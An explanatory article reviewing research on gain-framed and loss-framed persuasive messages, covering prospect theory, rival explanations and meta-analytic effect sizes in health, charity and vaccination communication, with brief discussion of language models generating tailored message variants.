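# Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Persuasion in Messages Written by Language Models

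## What are gain-framed and loss-framed messages?

A gain-framed message stresses the advantages of doing what it recommends, while a loss-framed message stresses the disadvantages of not doing it. For example, a gain-framed leaflet about sunscreen might read, "If you wear sunscreen, you will help keep your skin healthy." A loss-framed version might read, "If you do not wear sunscreen, you will put your skin at risk." Both recommend the same behaviour for the same reason.

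Public campaigns use both gain-framed and loss-framed messages. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* contrasts two American examples on smoking. The American Cancer Society has told smokers that their circulation and lung function improve once they quit. The Centers for Disease Control, the national public health agency, has run advertisements in which former smokers describe what they lost, including jaw bones and the ability to speak. Researchers have studied for decades which approach persuades more people. The question has come up again with language models, AI systems that can write either version on request.

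In the usual experiment, researchers write two versions of a message, assign people at random to read one of them, and compare the readers' attitudes, intentions or behaviour afterwards. In *Message framing and sunscreen use*, Detweiler, Bedell and colleagues (1999) gave each of 217 beach-goers one of four brochures, two gain-framed and two loss-framed, and then a coupon for a small bottle of sunscreen. People who had read a gain-framed brochure were more likely to ask for the sunscreen and to say they would apply it repeatedly.

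### Four forms of the two frames

A gain-framed message can promise either that something good will happen or that something bad will not. Carfora, Pastore and Catellani (2021), in *A Cognitive-Emotional Model to Explain Message Framing Effects*, tested messages about eating less red and processed meat. They used a scheme that splits each frame in two, which they credit to Cesario and colleagues. Applied to sunscreen, the scheme gives four kinds of sentence.

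| Broad frame | What the sentence describes | Label in the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | A good outcome obtained | Gain | If you wear sunscreen, your skin will stay smooth. |
| Gain frame | A bad outcome avoided | Non-loss | If you wear sunscreen, you will avoid painful burns. |
| Loss frame | A good outcome missed | Non-gain | If you go without sunscreen, you will miss the chance to keep your skin smooth. |
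| Loss frame | A bad outcome suffered | Loss | If you go without sunscreen, you will get painful burns. |

The labels can be confusing because "gain" and "loss" each name both a broad frame and one of that frame's two forms. Even specialists mix the forms up. Catellani, Biella and colleagues (2023), in *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity*, define all four forms correctly, but when describing their own materials they give "If you exercise regularly, you will avoid the risk of cardiovascular problems" as an example of a non-gain message. It is actually a non-loss message, which belongs to the gain frame, because it describes avoiding a bad outcome.

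The outcome each message describes also matters when interpreting an experiment. Suppose one group reads that sunscreen keeps skin smooth and another reads that going without it causes painful burns. If the message about burns persuades more people, that may be because readers care more about pain than about smoothness, and the frame may have had no effect. A cleaner comparison keeps the outcome the same in both messages. For example, one message could say that sunscreen prevents painful burns and the other that going without it causes them. Similarly, one could say that sunscreen keeps skin smooth and the other that people who go without it miss out on smooth skin.

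### Other things that go by the name of framing

Results on framing have long seemed contradictory. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed this to researchers using the word "framing" for different operations that involve different mental processes. They called the kind used to persuade people "goal framing" and distinguished it from two others.

One of these is risky choice framing, best known from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. Participants imagined an outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there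 was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, 78% chose the gamble. This pattern is central evidence for prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk.

That swing of 50 percentage points is no guide to the size of the effect in persuasion, because the tasks differ. In the disease problem, people choose between a safe option and a risky one with the same expected number of survivors, and the wording doesn't recommend either. A sunscreen message recommends one act and describes what follows from doing it or not doing it.

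Attribute framing describes the same property of a thing with either a favourable or an unfavourable label. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* gives the examples of ground beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat", and of a medical treatment with an 80% survival rate or a 20% mortality rate. People reliably rate the beef and the treatment more highly under the favourable label. These labels describe a property of a thing, not what will happen to readers who ignore a piece of advice.

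Political research often uses "frame" in a still looser sense, to mean the selection of one aspect of an issue over another. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of homelessness. A politician can talk about children losing their right to safe housing (a moral frame) or about the cost of emergency shelters (an economic frame), and these are different arguments. Brugman cites a review of experiments in political communication in which about nine in ten frames were of this kind, so a finding that "framing works" in politics is usually about the choice of argument. Similarly, a sunscreen campaign that switches from cancer to wrinkles changes its emphasis, but it can write about either in a gain frame or a loss frame. O'Keefe and Wu (2012), in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, a review of sun-protection experiments, therefore coded the kind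 of outcome separately from the frame.

Fear appeals are easily confused with loss frames because both describe what happens to people who ignore the advice. According to the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, an effective fear appeal has to arouse fear, which it does by describing physical or social harm that will come to people who do not comply. Such appeals work better with efficacy statements, which tell readers that the recommended act helps and that they can do it. A loss frame is defined by its wording alone. "You will miss the chance to keep your skin smooth" is loss-framed but will frighten almost nobody, while a gain-framed message can describe a melanoma in unpleasant detail and then explain how to avoid it.

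Experimenters can vary framing and fear separately. In a study included in O'Keefe and Wu's review, Lemieux, Hale and Mongeau compared gain and loss versions of high-fear messages and, separately, of low-fear messages. But loss framing and fear tend to occur together. According to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, loss frames about climate change produce more fear than gain frames do. So when a loss-framed message does better, researchers need to measure fear to judge whether it was responsible.

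### Why the two versions rarely carry the same information

Strictly speaking, a gain-framed message and its loss-framed partner are different claims. "If you wear sunscreen, your skin will stay healthy" does not entail "If you do not wear sunscreen, your skin will not stay healthy." An office worker who is rarely outdoors could reasonably accept the first and reject the second. Most readers probably infer the unstated claim anyway.

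Writers also find it hard to keep the strength of the claim constant. Skoric, Zhang and colleagues (2022) matched the themes and word counts of their messages in *Reducing the Use of Disposable Plastics through Public Engagement Campaigns*. In the gain version, people who give up single-use plastics "will save the wildlife" on land and at sea, while in the loss version that wildlife "will be devastated" if they don't stop. The loss version persuaded more of the Hong Kong participants. But "devastated" is a stronger and more vivid word than "save", so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the frame from that of the language.

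The disease problem has a similar flaw, even though its numbers match exactly. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who will survive. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* explains that the usual framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options mention only the good part, only the bad part or both.

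Sher and McKenzie add a subtler reason, which they call information leakage. Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, the speaker's choice between them gives the listener evidence. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, such as "the speaker thinks this treatment is good", and suppose the speaker is more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false. Then, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, C is more probable after the listener hears A than after hearing the alternative, B.

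For example, suppose doctors who favour a treatment quote its survival rate 80% of the time, doctors with doubts quote it 40% of the time, and both quote the mortality rate otherwise. A patient who starts out thinking both kinds of doctor equally likely should put the chance that this doctor favours the treatment at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after hearing the survival rate, and at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, after hearing the mortality rate. Patients who hear different rates are therefore right to feel differently about the treatment, even though they have learned the same medical fact.

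Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence for leakage of this kind with labels such as "75% lean", and less clear evidence in risky choices. They don't analyse persuasive messages, but their reasoning is easy to extend to them. A health agency that chooses to write about burns and tumours may give readers the impression that it considers the danger serious. A reader who responds to that impression is drawing a sensible inference about the agency, so the response isn't necessarily irrational.

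### Language models, prompts and tailoring

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. A prompt might read, "Write a 50-word message asking building workers to use sunscreen, and mention only what they stand to lose if they don't." Tailoring means fitting a message to known traits of one recipient or of a defined audience, in this case building workers. A sender can tailor the frame, as well as the arguments, examples and tone.

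None of this strictly requires a language model. Catellani and colleagues prepared messages about exercise in all four forms and sent each of 564 Italian adults two weeks of messages in one form. They used the responses to build a statistical model that predicts, from a new person's answers to a few questions, which form is most likely to strengthen that person's intention to exercise. They then put this procedure into a chatbot. A sender who works this way needs a stock of messages in every form. Fourteen arguments in four forms for ten audiences come to 560 messages, which a language model can write much faster than a copywriter.

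Choosing between a gain frame and a loss frame makes almost no difference on average, so an organisation that can afford only two leaflets has little reason to worry about it. The choice may matter more to an organisation that can produce hundreds of variants at little cost, because it can test them all and keep whatever works best for each group of readers. This helps only if different readers respond differently to the variants, and in a repeatable way.

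### How to read an effect size

Studies measure persuasion on different scales, so reviewers convert the results to a common unit. One such unit is d, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If readers of one message score 5.06 on a scale of intention, readers of the other score 5.00, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.06. Another unit is r, which expresses the same difference as a correlation between the message people read and how far it persuaded them. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. For two groups of equal size,

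d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so when r is small, d is about twice as large.

An r of 0.03 corresponds to a d of about 0.06. If scores for both messages follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a random reader of the better message scores higher than a random reader of the other is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives Φ(0.042), or 51.7%, compared with 50% if the messages were equally effective.

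The same r can also describe a difference in how many people follow the advice. If about half of all readers follow it, an r of 0.03 means roughly 51.5% do so in one group and 48.5% in the other, a gap of three percentage points. If only about 5% follow it, the gap shrinks to around 1.3 points. In a campaign that reaches a million people, the smaller gap would amount to about 13,000 people, provided the effect is real and shows up in behaviour as well as in questionnaires.

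Any estimate from a sample is partly luck, so researchers use confidence intervals to help judge whether an effect is real. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. O'Keefe and Wu pooled 33 comparisons of gain-framed and loss-framed messages about sun protection, with 4,168 participants, and gave a positive sign to results that favoured the gain frame. The average r was −0.020, with an interval from −0.060 to 0.019. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and we can't conclude from these data that either frame is better. The interval is also narrow, which suggests that any average difference is small. Even at the far end, an r of −0.060, a random reader of the loss-framed message would outscore a random reader of the gain-framed one only about 53.4% of the time.

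Single studies are much less precise. One of the 33 comparisons had 58 participants and an r of 0.174 in favor of the gain frame, with an interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.41. That result is compatible with either a large gain-frame advantage or a small loss-frame one. Results for individual pairs of messages ranged from −0.191 to 0.191, even though the interval around the pooled average is narrow. Much of that spread is the noise expected from small samples, though O'Keefe and Wu's figures show somewhat more variation than chance alone would usually produce.

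## Why might one frame persuade more than the other?

The best-known explanation comes from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose between gambles. Health psychologists used it to predict that gain frames suit some behaviours and loss frames suit others. Rival explanations are based on the extra weight people give to bad news, the feelings a message arouses, or the resistance it provokes. These explanations differ in which frame they predict will be more persuasive and when, so experiments can help distinguish them.

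### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, which is often their current situation. Anything better than that point is a gain and anything worse is a loss. Economists have traditionally assumed that people instead judge a bet by the total wealth it could leave them with, which Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered psychologically unrealistic. Someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, not about their savings plus or minus $20.

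A value function then describes how good or bad each gain or loss feels. It has two important properties. The first is diminishing sensitivity: the step from winning $10 to winning $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same goes for losses. The second is loss aversion: losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, expressed both in a formula. For an amount x,

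value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the multiplier of 2.25 produces the loss aversion. A gain of 100 has a value of 57.5, while a loss of 100 has a value of −129.5. Both parameters are medians from just 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums. In the same experiment, the typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least about $202.

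The formula can reproduce the disease problem, in which most people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but gambled when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, attributed the switch to people's opposite attitudes to risk when facing gains and losses. People who read "saved" tend to take all 600 dying as their reference point and count each survivor as a gain, while those who read "die" tend to start from nobody dying and count each death as a loss.

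Suppose people value lives by the same formula as dollars. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 105.9. Saving all 600 is worth 278.5, but a one-third chance of doing so is worth a third of that, or 92.8, so the certain option is better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths have a value of −438.5 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −417.7, so the gamble is less bad. In prospect theory, people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. On the 1992 estimates, a two-thirds chance of a loss is weighted as only about 0.56, which makes the gamble look better still.

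Loss aversion does not explain this reversal. Its multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options in the version about deaths, so it cannot change which one people prefer. People switch to the gamble because of diminishing sensitivity and the way they weigh probabilities. This matters for persuasion because loss aversion and these other parts of the theory lead to different predictions about messages, and writers on framing often fail to distinguish them.

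### From gambles to mammograms

Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken applied prospect theory to health messages in a 1987 study of breast self-examination. Ten years later, Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey turned the idea into a general rule. Rothman has since set out the reasoning in *Initiatives to Motivate Change*.

1. People avoid risks when they are thinking about gains and accept them more readily when they are thinking about losses.
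2. A gain-framed message makes readers think about gains, and a loss-framed message makes them think about losses.
3. A gain frame should therefore favour behaviour that seems safe, and a loss frame should favour behaviour that seems risky.
4. Detection behaviour, such as having a mammogram, seems risky because it may reveal an illness. Prevention behaviour, such as using sunscreen, seems safe because it keeps a healthy person healthy.
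5. Loss frames should therefore work better for detection, and gain frames for prevention.

The rule is simple enough to put in a prompt, which helps explain its appeal, but its division of behaviours into prevention and detection is a shortcut. In principle, the outcome depends on how risky each reader finds the behaviour. Rothman gives the example of a woman who has had several clear mammograms. She may find mammograms reassuring, in which case a gain frame should work better, or she may feel that her luck is bound to run out, in which case a loss frame should.

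Detweiler and colleagues tested the prevention half of the rule on beach-goers, and the gain-framed brochures worked better, as predicted. Rothman lists other studies that fit the rule, including some that found loss-frame advantages for mammography, HIV testing and cholesterol screening, and describes the overall support as strong. *The effect of promotional health message framing on the perceived benefit*, a 2025 mammography study, still repeats the rule as guidance.

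### Problems with the derivation

A health message doesn't offer the choice that prospect theory describes, between a certain outcome and a gamble with known odds. For the theory to apply, the reader of a leaflet about mammograms would have to imagine the alternative, think about it in the same frame, and decide that one of the two options is the sure thing. It is hard to see which one that would be. A woman who skips a mammogram still doesn't know whether she has cancer, and having the test, if anything, reduces her uncertainty.

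The message also does not clearly set a reference point. "If you wear sunscreen, you will keep your skin healthy" is gain-framed, but readers with healthy skin may take that as their starting point, so keeping it is no change for them. Both this sentence and its loss-framed counterpart then bring to mind the same possible loss.

The word "risky" also changes meaning between steps 1 and 4. For Tversky and Kahneman, a risky option has a wider spread of possible outcomes, both better and worse. *Understanding Consumer Responses to Product Risk Information* (Cox, Cox and Zimet, 2006) illustrates this with a choice between a certain loss of $2,000 and a 50% chance of losing $4,000. People gamble because it is their only chance of losing nothing. In the health version, "risky" means that something bad might happen, such as a doctor finding a tumour. Cox and colleagues liken taking a test that is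 risky in this sense to "psychological Russian roulette". Someone who stays at home avoids the bad news, at least for now, so they face no certain loss that taking the test could help them escape.

If readers also consider the long-term benefits of early detection, as a defender might reply, then skipping the test becomes the dangerous choice, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a loss frame to work better. Cox and colleagues add that many prevention behaviours carry short-term risks too. Some people avoid flu shots, for example, because they fear pain and side effects. The researchers also cite evidence that people who are more anxious about a disease tend to seek more screening, which suggests that many look beyond the immediate risk of bad news.

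### Does perceived risk decide which frame works?

A prediction can be right even if its derivation is wrong, so these objections don't show that the rule is false. Comparing a mammogram study with a sunscreen study can't show whether it is true either, since the two acts also differ in cost, discomfort and the disease involved. A better test is to describe the same act as prevention to some people and as detection to others. Rothman, Salovey and three colleagues did this in two experiments published in 1999, and Rothman treats the results as clear evidence for the rule. The second experiment produced the predicted pattern. But Cox and colleagues point out that the predicted interaction between the frame and the product's function did not appear in the first experiment, which they consider the only earlier test to hold the product's other features constant.

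Cox and colleagues then ran a fuller test with 282 American business students. Each student read an advertisement for an imaginary lotion that a doctor would apply and that was said either to prevent skin cancer or to detect it. The advertisement was either gain-framed or loss-framed, and it described the lotion either as very safe or as generally safe with a chance of a temporary rash. The students then rated how risky the lotion seemed, how good it was and how likely they were to use it.

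The first step in the explanation failed because students saw the two lotions as about equally risky, giving the detection lotion an average rating of 3.60 on a seven-point scale and the prevention lotion 3.53. The lotion's function also didn't affect which frame worked better. The possible rash raised the average risk rating from 3.2 to 3.9, but students responded to it in the opposite way from what the rule implies.

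| Frame | Rating of the lotion described as very safe | Rating of the lotion with a possible rash |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Loss frame | 4.77 | 4.08 |

The rule implies that readers of loss-framed messages should be more willing to accept a risk. But here they rated the riskier lotion much lower, while readers of gain-framed messages hardly reacted to the rash. Intentions to use the lotion followed the same pattern.

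This is good evidence against the rule as a general law about risky products, but weaker evidence about screening. Getting a rash is a different kind of risk from learning that you have cancer, and people probably dread an imaginary lotion in a classroom less than a real scan. Rothman cites three screening studies in which responses to the frame did tend to depend on how people saw the test. Even so, the rule is a poor basis for choosing a frame, because it stops working when researchers hold everything else constant.

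Some researchers have tested another meaning of risk, the reader's own chance of falling ill. *Effectiveness of message framing on women's intention to perform cytomegalovirus prevention behaviors* predicted that loss frames would work better among women who felt at risk from cytomegalovirus, a common infection that can harm a baby during pregnancy. Among the 471 women who felt at risk, the frame made no significant difference to their intentions. The prediction may not follow from prospect theory anyway. A woman who thinks infection is likely should see ignoring the advice as the risky option. If gain frames make people avoid risks, a gain-framed message should persuade her more.

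### Does bad news simply weigh more?

A simpler argument uses loss aversion and ignores attitudes to gambling. Suppose a reader values the benefit of sunscreen at 100 units. If she sees the benefit as a gain, then by the 1992 formula using sunscreen is worth 57.5 more to her than not using it. If she sees going without sunscreen as a loss of 100, using it is worth 129.5 more. Loss-framed messages should then persuade many more people, whatever the behaviour.

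In O'Keefe and Wu's pooled sun-protection experiments, gain-framed and loss-framed messages persuaded people about equally well. One plausible explanation is that changing the wording does not move the reader's reference point. People who bet on a coin toss stand to win or lose definite sums within seconds, whereas a sunscreen leaflet describes uncertain outcomes that may be decades away.

Loss aversion also can't explain why loss frames would suit detection in particular. *The effect of promotional health message framing on the perceived benefit* recommends loss-framed messages for mammography partly because they induce loss aversion. But the same reasoning would favour loss-framed messages for sunscreen, where the prevention/detection rule recommends a gain frame.

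In another version of the argument, the extra weight comes from the bad outcome itself, not the frame. People often pay more attention to bad things than to equally good ones, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. "You will avoid painful burns" and "you will get painful burns" both mention burns, though the first is gain-framed. On this account, both should persuade more than messages about smooth skin, and there is no reason to expect much difference between the two burn messages.

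### Do frames work through emotion?

A gain-framed message usually describes a good outcome and a loss-framed message a bad one, so they might persuade by making people hopeful or afraid. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis of 25 effects with 5,772 participants, found that gain frames produced more positive emotion (d = 0.31) and loss frames more negative emotion (d = 0.22). At d = 0.31, a random reader of a gain-framed message would feel more positive than a random reader of a loss-framed one about 59% of the time. This effect is small, but it is several times larger than the usual difference in persuasion between the two frames.

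The meta-analysis also found that positive emotions strengthened the influence of gain frames and negative emotions strengthened the influence of loss frames, although the result for positive emotions only just reached statistical significance. If both effects are real, they would offset each other when the frames are compared, which could explain why the average difference is so small. For instance, suppose that an extra standard deviation of positive emotion increases persuasion by 0.2 standard deviations, and an extra standard deviation of negative emotion increases it by 0.3. The gain frame would then add 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062 standard deviations of persuasion through positive emotion, and the loss frame would add 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.066 through negative emotion. Both messages would have influenced their readers, but the difference between them would be only 0.004.

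The two multipliers in that calculation are invented. Real ones are hard to estimate because experimenters can randomly assign which frame people read, but not how they feel. Someone who feels hopeful after reading about exercise may already have been keen to exercise, so hope could be correlated with persuasion without causing it.

Cox and colleagues tested their advertisements on 70 students and found half of the expected emotional pattern. Students who read gain-framed advertisements reported more hopefulness than those who read loss-framed ones, with averages of 3.88 and 2.98 on a seven-point scale, but the two groups were equally anxious. The researchers used this to explain the results with the rash, suggesting that people in a good mood worry less about minor risks. In a follow-up study, 213 patients at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases read messages about hepatitis B vaccination.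 Readers of gain-framed messages largely ignored temporary drawbacks, such as the pain of the injection, but still gave weight to possible lasting harm. Readers of loss-framed messages were put off by both.

Carfora, Biella and Catellani (2022), in *Affective components in promoting physical activity*, tested all four forms of message on 250 Italians who exercised too little. People in four groups received one message a day for 15 days, while a fifth group received none. Compared with that control group, people who read gain messages ended up with warmer feelings about exercise, which the researchers attributed mainly to hope. People who read non-gain messages, which describe good outcomes that inactive people miss, also ended up with warmer feelings. These two forms belong to opposite frames but both concern good outcomes, so the effect may have come from mentioning the pleasures of exercise,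 whichever frame the message used. But with only about 50 people per group, the experiment can't rule out modest effects from the other two forms.

### Do loss frames provoke resistance?

People who feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom often become angry and argue back, which psychologists call reactance. A message that dwells on what will go wrong if readers disobey might well provoke it. This would give gain frames an advantage, especially with readers who dislike being told what to do.

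The available evidence does not support the idea that one frame persuades more because the other provokes more reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined results from 33 studies and found no significant difference between gain and loss frames in anger (r = −0.03), negative thoughts (r = −0.01) or reactance overall (r = −0.02). Each average included only six to twelve effects, so a small difference remains possible, but it could hardly affect persuasion much. The correlation between anger and persuasion was −0.23, so even if the difference in anger were real, its indirect effect on persuasion would be about 0.03 × 0.23, or an r of 0.007.

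Controlling language, meaning wording that threatens readers' freedom to choose, did provoke resistance, or reactance (r = 0.20). A writer can use such language in either frame. For example, "You must wear sunscreen to keep your skin healthy" is gain-framed but controlling, while "People who go without sunscreen miss out on smoother skin" is loss-framed but leaves the choice to the reader. If an experimenter puts "must" in only one of two messages, any resistance may be due to that word rather than the frame.

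Readers can also resist less openly, by playing down the threat. Rothman describes experiments by Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle in which people who learned they had a health problem judged it less serious and more common. In a related study, people told they had high cholesterol minimised the problem but still became more interested in treatment. A loss-framed message could therefore seem to fail on a questionnaire that measures only how serious people think the danger is, even if it prompted them to seek help.

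### What each account predicts

| Account | Which message should persuade more | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to risk | Gain frame for prevention, loss frame for detection; loss frame for anyone who finds the act risky | The better frame does not depend on how risky people find the act |
| Loss aversion | Loss frame, for every kind of behaviour | The two frames do equally well on average |
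| Negativity bias | A message that names a bad outcome, in either frame | Good and bad outcomes persuade equally well within the same frame |
| Emotion | The frame that arouses the more motivating feeling in that audience | Frames change feelings, but the change makes no difference to persuasion |
| Resistance | Gain frame, especially for readers who dislike being told what to do | Loss frames provoke no more anger or counter-argument than gain frames |

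Many results fit more than one explanation. If a loss-framed leaflet leads more women to book mammograms, that could be because they see the test as risky, because losses weigh more with them than gains, or because the leaflet frightened them. Adding a prevention behaviour to the experiment would help separate the first two explanations, since loss aversion predicts that the loss frame will still persuade more, while the account based on risk predicts that it will persuade less. An average difference near zero could mean that the frame does nothing, or that it helps with some readers and backfires with others.

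## How much does the frame change persuasion, in health and elsewhere?

On average, the choice between a gain frame and a loss frame makes very little difference to persuasion. Reviewers have pooled hundreds of comparisons, and most of the average effects are within a few hundredths of zero on the r scale. The main exception is that gain frames have a modest advantage in messages about prevention, which appears in measures of behavior but not of attitudes or intentions.

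Researchers need to separate three outcomes. An attitude is how favourably someone regards an act, an intention is a plan to do it, and behaviour is doing it. A smoker can think well of quitting, and even plan to quit, without ever stopping. Many experiments measure only attitudes or intentions because people can report them in a questionnaire minutes after reading the message. Measuring behaviour usually takes weeks or months and often relies on what people report about themselves.

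### What the main reviews found

Daniel O'Keefe, co-author of the sun-protection review described earlier, wrote three of the largest reviews with Jakob Jensen. The reviews covered messages on any subject (2006), disease prevention (2007) and disease detection (2009). All three combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single measure of persuasion. *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2011) analysed behaviour separately.

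More recent reviews cover narrower subjects. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2024) covers vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pools trials with adults who exercised too little. *The Relative Effectiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages in Charity Advertising* (2020) is a meta-analysis of appeals for money and organ donation. In the table, a positive r or d means that gain frames were more persuasive.

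| Review | Subject | Evidence | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2006 | Any | 165 effects, 50,780 people | Combined | No significant difference overall |
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2007 | Prevention | 93 studies, 21,656 people | Combined | r = 0.03, significant |
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009 | Detection | 53 studies, 9,145 people | Combined | r = −0.04, significant |
| Gallagher and Updegraff | Prevention and detection | 94 studies, 189 effects | Behaviour separate from attitudes and intentions | r = 0.083 for prevention behaviour; no significant difference for attitudes and intentions, or for detection |
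| Gong and colleagues | HPV vaccination | 19 studies, 5,124 people | Separate, with no pooled average | Intentions lean weakly towards loss frames; uptake about equal in the only study that measured it |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exercise | 10 trials, 1,355 people | Separate | d = −0.60 for attitudes, 0.10 for intentions, 0.15 for behaviour; none significant |
| *The Relative Effectiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages in Charity Advertising* | Charity and organ donation | 27 studies, 9,298 people | Combined | r = 0.002, not significant |

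O'Keefe and Jensen's results for prevention and detection are in the directions the prevention/detection rule predicts, but both differences are tiny. At an r of −0.04, a randomly chosen reader of the loss-framed message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the gain-framed one about 52% of the time.

Each difference also seems to come from a single topic. The prevention result was due to messages about dental hygiene, and the detection result to messages about breast cancer. O'Keefe and Jensen found no significant difference for safer sex, skin cancer prevention, or diet and nutrition. The review had enough participants to detect small differences on those topics, so a lack of data is not a good explanation. If gain frames suited prevention because prevention feels safe, they should have helped with sunscreen and condoms as well as with flossing.

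### Why two reviews of prevention disagree

Gallagher and Updegraff's average gain-frame advantage for prevention behaviour (r = 0.083) is almost three times O'Keefe and Jensen's, and it comes from different topics, particularly skin cancer prevention, smoking cessation and physical activity. The effect is still small, but it could matter to a health agency. If about half of all readers follow the advice, roughly 54% of those who read the gain-framed message do so, compared with 46% of those who read the loss-framed one.

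The reviews differ partly because they averaged different outcomes, so both could be right. Suppose the frame has no effect on attitudes or intentions and an effect of 0.083 on behaviour. A reviewer who averages all three will report 0.083 / 3, or about 0.028, which is very close to O'Keefe and Jensen's figure. The match is partly luck, since many studies measure only one or two of the outcomes.

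They also used different studies. Gallagher and Updegraff's 94 studies covered detection as well as prevention, and all came from peer-reviewed publications. Their analysis of prevention behaviour included only about 32 effects, so the average is uncertain. The average's p-value of 0.002 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.14, and the lower end matches O'Keefe and Jensen's average.

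It is odd that a frame would change what people do without changing what they think or plan. Perhaps most participants already approve of sunscreen and exercise, so their attitudes have little room to improve, but a well-worded message can still prompt them to act. The studies of behaviour may also have involved different people and topics from the studies of attitudes. If so, the difference in results has little to do with whether a study measured behaviour or attitudes. Journals may also have been more willing to publish behavioural studies when they found an effect.

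If a message works as a prompt, its effect should be strongest straight away. Consistent with this, Gallagher and Updegraff found an average r of 0.150 when researchers measured prevention behaviour immediately, as when Detweiler and colleagues offered beach-goers a sunscreen coupon, and 0.077 when researchers measured it later. However, only six effects were immediate. The difference was significant in an analysis that assumed one true effect common to all studies (p = 0.009), but not in the more cautious analysis that let the true effect vary from study to study (p = 0.178).

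The newer evidence on exercise is close to the estimate of 0.083, although it shows no significant difference between the frames. Jiang and colleagues pooled eight trials, with 1,110 participants, that measured how much people exercised. They estimated a d of 0.15 in favour of gain frames, which corresponds to an r of about 0.075. The confidence interval for d runs from −0.04 to 0.34, so the result is compatible with a modest gain-frame advantage or none at all. Jiang and colleagues treat their result as different from earlier findings on behaviour and suggest that inactive people may lack the motivation to respond to framing, but the smaller sample alone may explain why the difference was not significant.

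Their averages for the other outcomes are less informative. For intentions, d was 0.10, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.33. For attitudes, d was −0.60, which would be a large advantage for loss frames, but the interval runs from −2.09 to 0.90. Only three trials measured attitudes, and their results varied so much that the average means very little.

Jiang and colleagues also report that gain frames did better at changing behaviour in the general population, rather than in patients with a particular illness or injury, and in younger adults, aged 18 to 59. The general-population estimate of 0.39, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.55, appears to be a misprint. An estimate of this kind should lie in the middle of its interval, which is 0.29, and that value would also fit the reported p-value of 0.03. These subgroup results are suggestive at best, because most of the trials measured exercise by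 questionnaire and only two described their randomisation well enough for the reviewers to rate the risk of bias from it as low.

### Vaccination: a lean in intentions, none in uptake

Studies of HPV vaccination slightly favour a loss frame, even though the usual rule is to use a gain frame for prevention behaviours such as getting vaccinated. Gong and colleagues list 12 trials that compared how the two frames affected intentions. Eight found stronger intentions with a loss frame, three found no significant difference, and one found that the loss frame weakened intentions.

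Counting studies in this way exaggerates the case for loss frames. At least four of the eight found the advantage only among some participants or under some conditions. In one it appeared among women who had risky sex or were strongly motivated to avoid harm, in another among people who thought themselves unlikely to catch the virus, and in a third when the message had a red box around it. A count also gives a study of 100 people the same weight as one of 700 and leaves out the size of the differences. Gong and colleagues didn't calculate an average because the studies' methods varied too much, but they note that an earlier meta-analysis by O'Keefe and Xiaoli Nan found no difference between the frames for vaccination in general.

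Only one of the 19 studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. Mary Gerend and a colleague showed 739 young women a gain-framed video, a loss-framed video or one without framed information. Ten months later, about 6% had received at least one dose, and the rates were almost the same in each group. But the study could have missed a noticeable difference between the videos. If the groups were of equal size, each contained only about 15 vaccinated women, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was around four percentage points in either direction.

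A group that sees no message is also useful when two messages do equally well, because only a comparison with that group can show whether both messages worked regardless of frame or neither did anything. Satybaldiyeva, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Association between Message Framing and Intention to Vaccinate*, included such a group in an experiment on hepatitis A with 472 Americans recruited online. The other participants saw a message made to look like a Twitter post from a local health group. It was either gain-framed or loss-framed and concerned either the reader or the wider community.

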